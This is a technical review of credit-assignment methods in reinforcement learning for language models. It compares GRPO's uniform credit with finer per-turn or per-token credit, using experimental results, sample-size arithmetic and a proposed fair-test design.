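Most training methods for language models use one signal for the whole output, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Pang and Wang showed that GRPO, which works this way, still credits each step correctly in its average update over large groups, apart from a rescaling of each question. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO provides no credit within a rollout, which is true of any single rollout but not of that average. The disagreement is about how many rollouts are needed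 for the average to credit steps correctly.

A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose the model chooses equally often between two ways of doing a step, one of which raises the success rate by $\delta$, and about half of all rollouts succeed. With $N$ rollouts, the measured difference between the two choices has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For $\delta$ to be twice the standard error,

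$$N=\frac{4}{\delta^2}.$$

A difference of 50 percentage points requires 16 rollouts, and a difference of 5 points requires 1,600. The rollouts can come from different questions if the same kind of choice recurs across them.

Resampling needs about 1,600 continuations to measure a difference of 5 points at a single step, whereas 1,600 complete rollouts provide information about all their steps at once. Resampling works better when the result depends mostly on what happened before the step, because it holds the earlier text fixed. It also works better when the few steps worth measuring are already known.

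Uniform credit is also simple because it needs no segment boundaries, saved environments or step scorer that the model could exploit. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) proposes rewards partway through an output but warns that instability from fine-grained signals may outweigh their benefits over long training. Uniform credit worked for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long responses, although finer credit might have trained the model faster.

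Long tasks weaken this case. A single step often has a smaller effect on the result, and each rollout takes more computation. The Interlock agent averages 84,300 tokens per attempt, so 1,600 rollouts would take about 135 million tokens. In their review of deep research systems, Li and colleagues call using one advantage per attempt simple and robust but potentially slow to credit important early steps. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) adds that many extra rollouts differ only in unimportant tokens, formatting or random events in the environment.

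A long task with one decisive choice can be easier to learn from than a short one with many small choices, so length alone doesn't determine how bad the problem is. In the July version of the survey, Zhang cautions that no universal multiplier relates noise to length, which qualifies the estimate of a hundredfold loss over 100 turns. Zhang conjectures that computation may be better used on extra rollouts for short reasoning tasks and on finer credit for long agent tasks, but found no paper that tests this systematically.

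### Comparisons with the same rollouts or the same budget

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, came close to changing only how credit was assigned. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, handled simulated retail requests, and a program checked the final database. For each random seed, they collected one batch of rollouts and trained several copies of the model on it, with a single policy update each. Some copies received a reward of 0 or 1 for success, and others a graded reward for partial progress in the database. The table shows how well the final state met the required conditions on held-out tasks, averaged over five seeds (four for the random turns).

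| Reward | Turns that received the credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.522 |
| Success or failure | All | 0.484 |
| Graded | All | 0.563 |
| Graded | Turns that advanced the database | 0.510 |
| Graded | Random turns | 0.513 |

The graded reward raised the score by 0.079 with no change in how credit was spread over the turns. A researcher who introduced a graded reward and finer credit together could easily attribute this gain to the finer credit. Concentrating credit on turns with visible progress removed most of the gain, and concentrating it on randomly chosen turns worked about as well as choosing them by progress.

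The same pattern appeared on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. Over eight seeds, crediting only the turns the checker could see gave a success rate 3.6 percentage points lower than uniform credit, and crediting random turns gave one 3.4 points lower. With a Llama model, concentrated credit did 4.8 points worse than uniform credit over 32 seeds.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that giving credit to enough turns matters more than picking the right ones. A successful retail request took five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of rollouts only one turn visibly advanced the database. Their targeted rule therefore gave no credit for looking up the customer, the order or the product.

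The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that this measure of progress is a poor estimate of credit. An agent can't exchange an order it hasn't found, so looking up the order raises the chance of success and should earn credit. When Zhou and colleagues also credited each turn with the progress made after it, the result was about as good as with credit for every turn. The comparison is also clean only for the first update, because the copies then start to collect different data.

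*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for finer credit. In its method, PROVER, an outside model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and chooses up to four consecutive turns that seem decisive. PROVER then restores the environment to its state before and after those turns and samples eight continuations from each point. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before them, PROVER adds the difference to the turns' ordinary advantage.

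The control, budget-matched GRPO, uses the same number of extra rollouts but keeps uniform credit. The table gives average percentage scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| Budget-matched GRPO | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch, outside model scores the actions | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen turns | – | 59.7 |
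| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra rollouts alone didn't help, and neither did measuring randomly chosen turns. The gain depended on using the outside model to choose which turns to measure. That model adds information that GRPO lacks, but CriticSearch used the same model and gained less, so the measurements from continuations probably contributed too.

PROVER's bonus is a biased correction to GRPO because the method discards negative estimates. If a segment has no effect and the success rate is 50%, it still gets an average bonus of about 0.10 by chance. The published spread comes from three evaluations rather than repeated training, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The budget match also doesn't account for training time. On the search task, a PROVER step took 2.25 minutes and a GRPO step took 1.39, so GRPO could have trained for 62% more steps in the same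 time.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) trains each method five times with the same budget. Best accuracy averaged 61.7% for CompPO, which uses the network's architecture to assign credit, and 56.2% for GRPO. Every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. However, GRPO had only four responses per question, and the paper ran its control with larger groups only once.

Finer credit may also save computation without improving accuracy much. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) assigns credit to individual tokens using one rollout per question, and compares this method with GRPO using eight rollouts over the same 100 steps. With Qwen3-8B, the new method trained 1.21 times as fast as GRPO in mathematics, 1.46 times as fast in programming and 2.30 times as fast on ALFWorld. It was more accurate than GRPO in mathematics but less accurate on the other two. Some of the speedup comes from generating less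 text, since the new method also uses fewer rollouts. Training with one rollout, the same baseline and uniform credit would show how much the token credit contributes.

### A fair test

A fair test can begin with a shared batch, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The researcher samples rollouts from one model, saves their tokens and rewards, and computes several updates from the same starting parameters with the same optimizer. The researcher also holds fixed any step scores or measurements from continuations. Comparing four versions of the update then separates the effect of this extra information from the effect of how it is assigned.

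| Version | Use of the step information | Credit within a response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | Uniform |
| Pooled | Added to the reward for the whole response | Uniform |
| Finer | Same information as in the pooled version | Assigned by the method |
| Shuffled | Same information as in the pooled version | The method's credits, moved to random steps |

The pooled version shows how much the information helps without finer credit assignment. The finer version differs from it only in where the credit goes. If the shuffled version does as well as the finer one, the gain doesn't depend on finding the right steps. With GDPO, each version that uses the rewards must also normalize them in the same way.

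*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a related control that gives every token a random weight between 0 and 1. Shuffling the method's credits is a stricter control because it also preserves how concentrated they are. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) instead shuffles the environment's feedback before the method assigns credit. On average, the largest share of credit that any token received within an action then fell from 0.38 to 0.21. This shows that the assignment responds to the feedback, but not that it improves training.

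The methods being compared should produce updates of similar size, since larger credits can act like a higher learning rate. Researchers can also compare each update with a reference gradient averaged over very many separate rollouts. If a method only reduces noise, its updates should be closer to the reference but have the same average. If the average differs, the method has changed the objective or introduced a bias, which may still be useful but needs its own justification.

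Full training runs are still necessary because an advantage after one update may disappear later. Once the models differ, their sampled tokens will too, so the researcher has to fix the questions and the total computation instead. That total should include continuations, judge calls and the time to restore environments. The uniform version can use any leftover computation for more rollouts.

Detecting small gains requires many training runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a one-point difference between methods equals two standard errors with 18 runs per method. With five runs per method, the difference would have to be about 1.9 points to reach that threshold. Repeating the test on tasks of 5, 20 and 80 turns with similar starting success rates would show whether the benefit of finer credit grows with task length.
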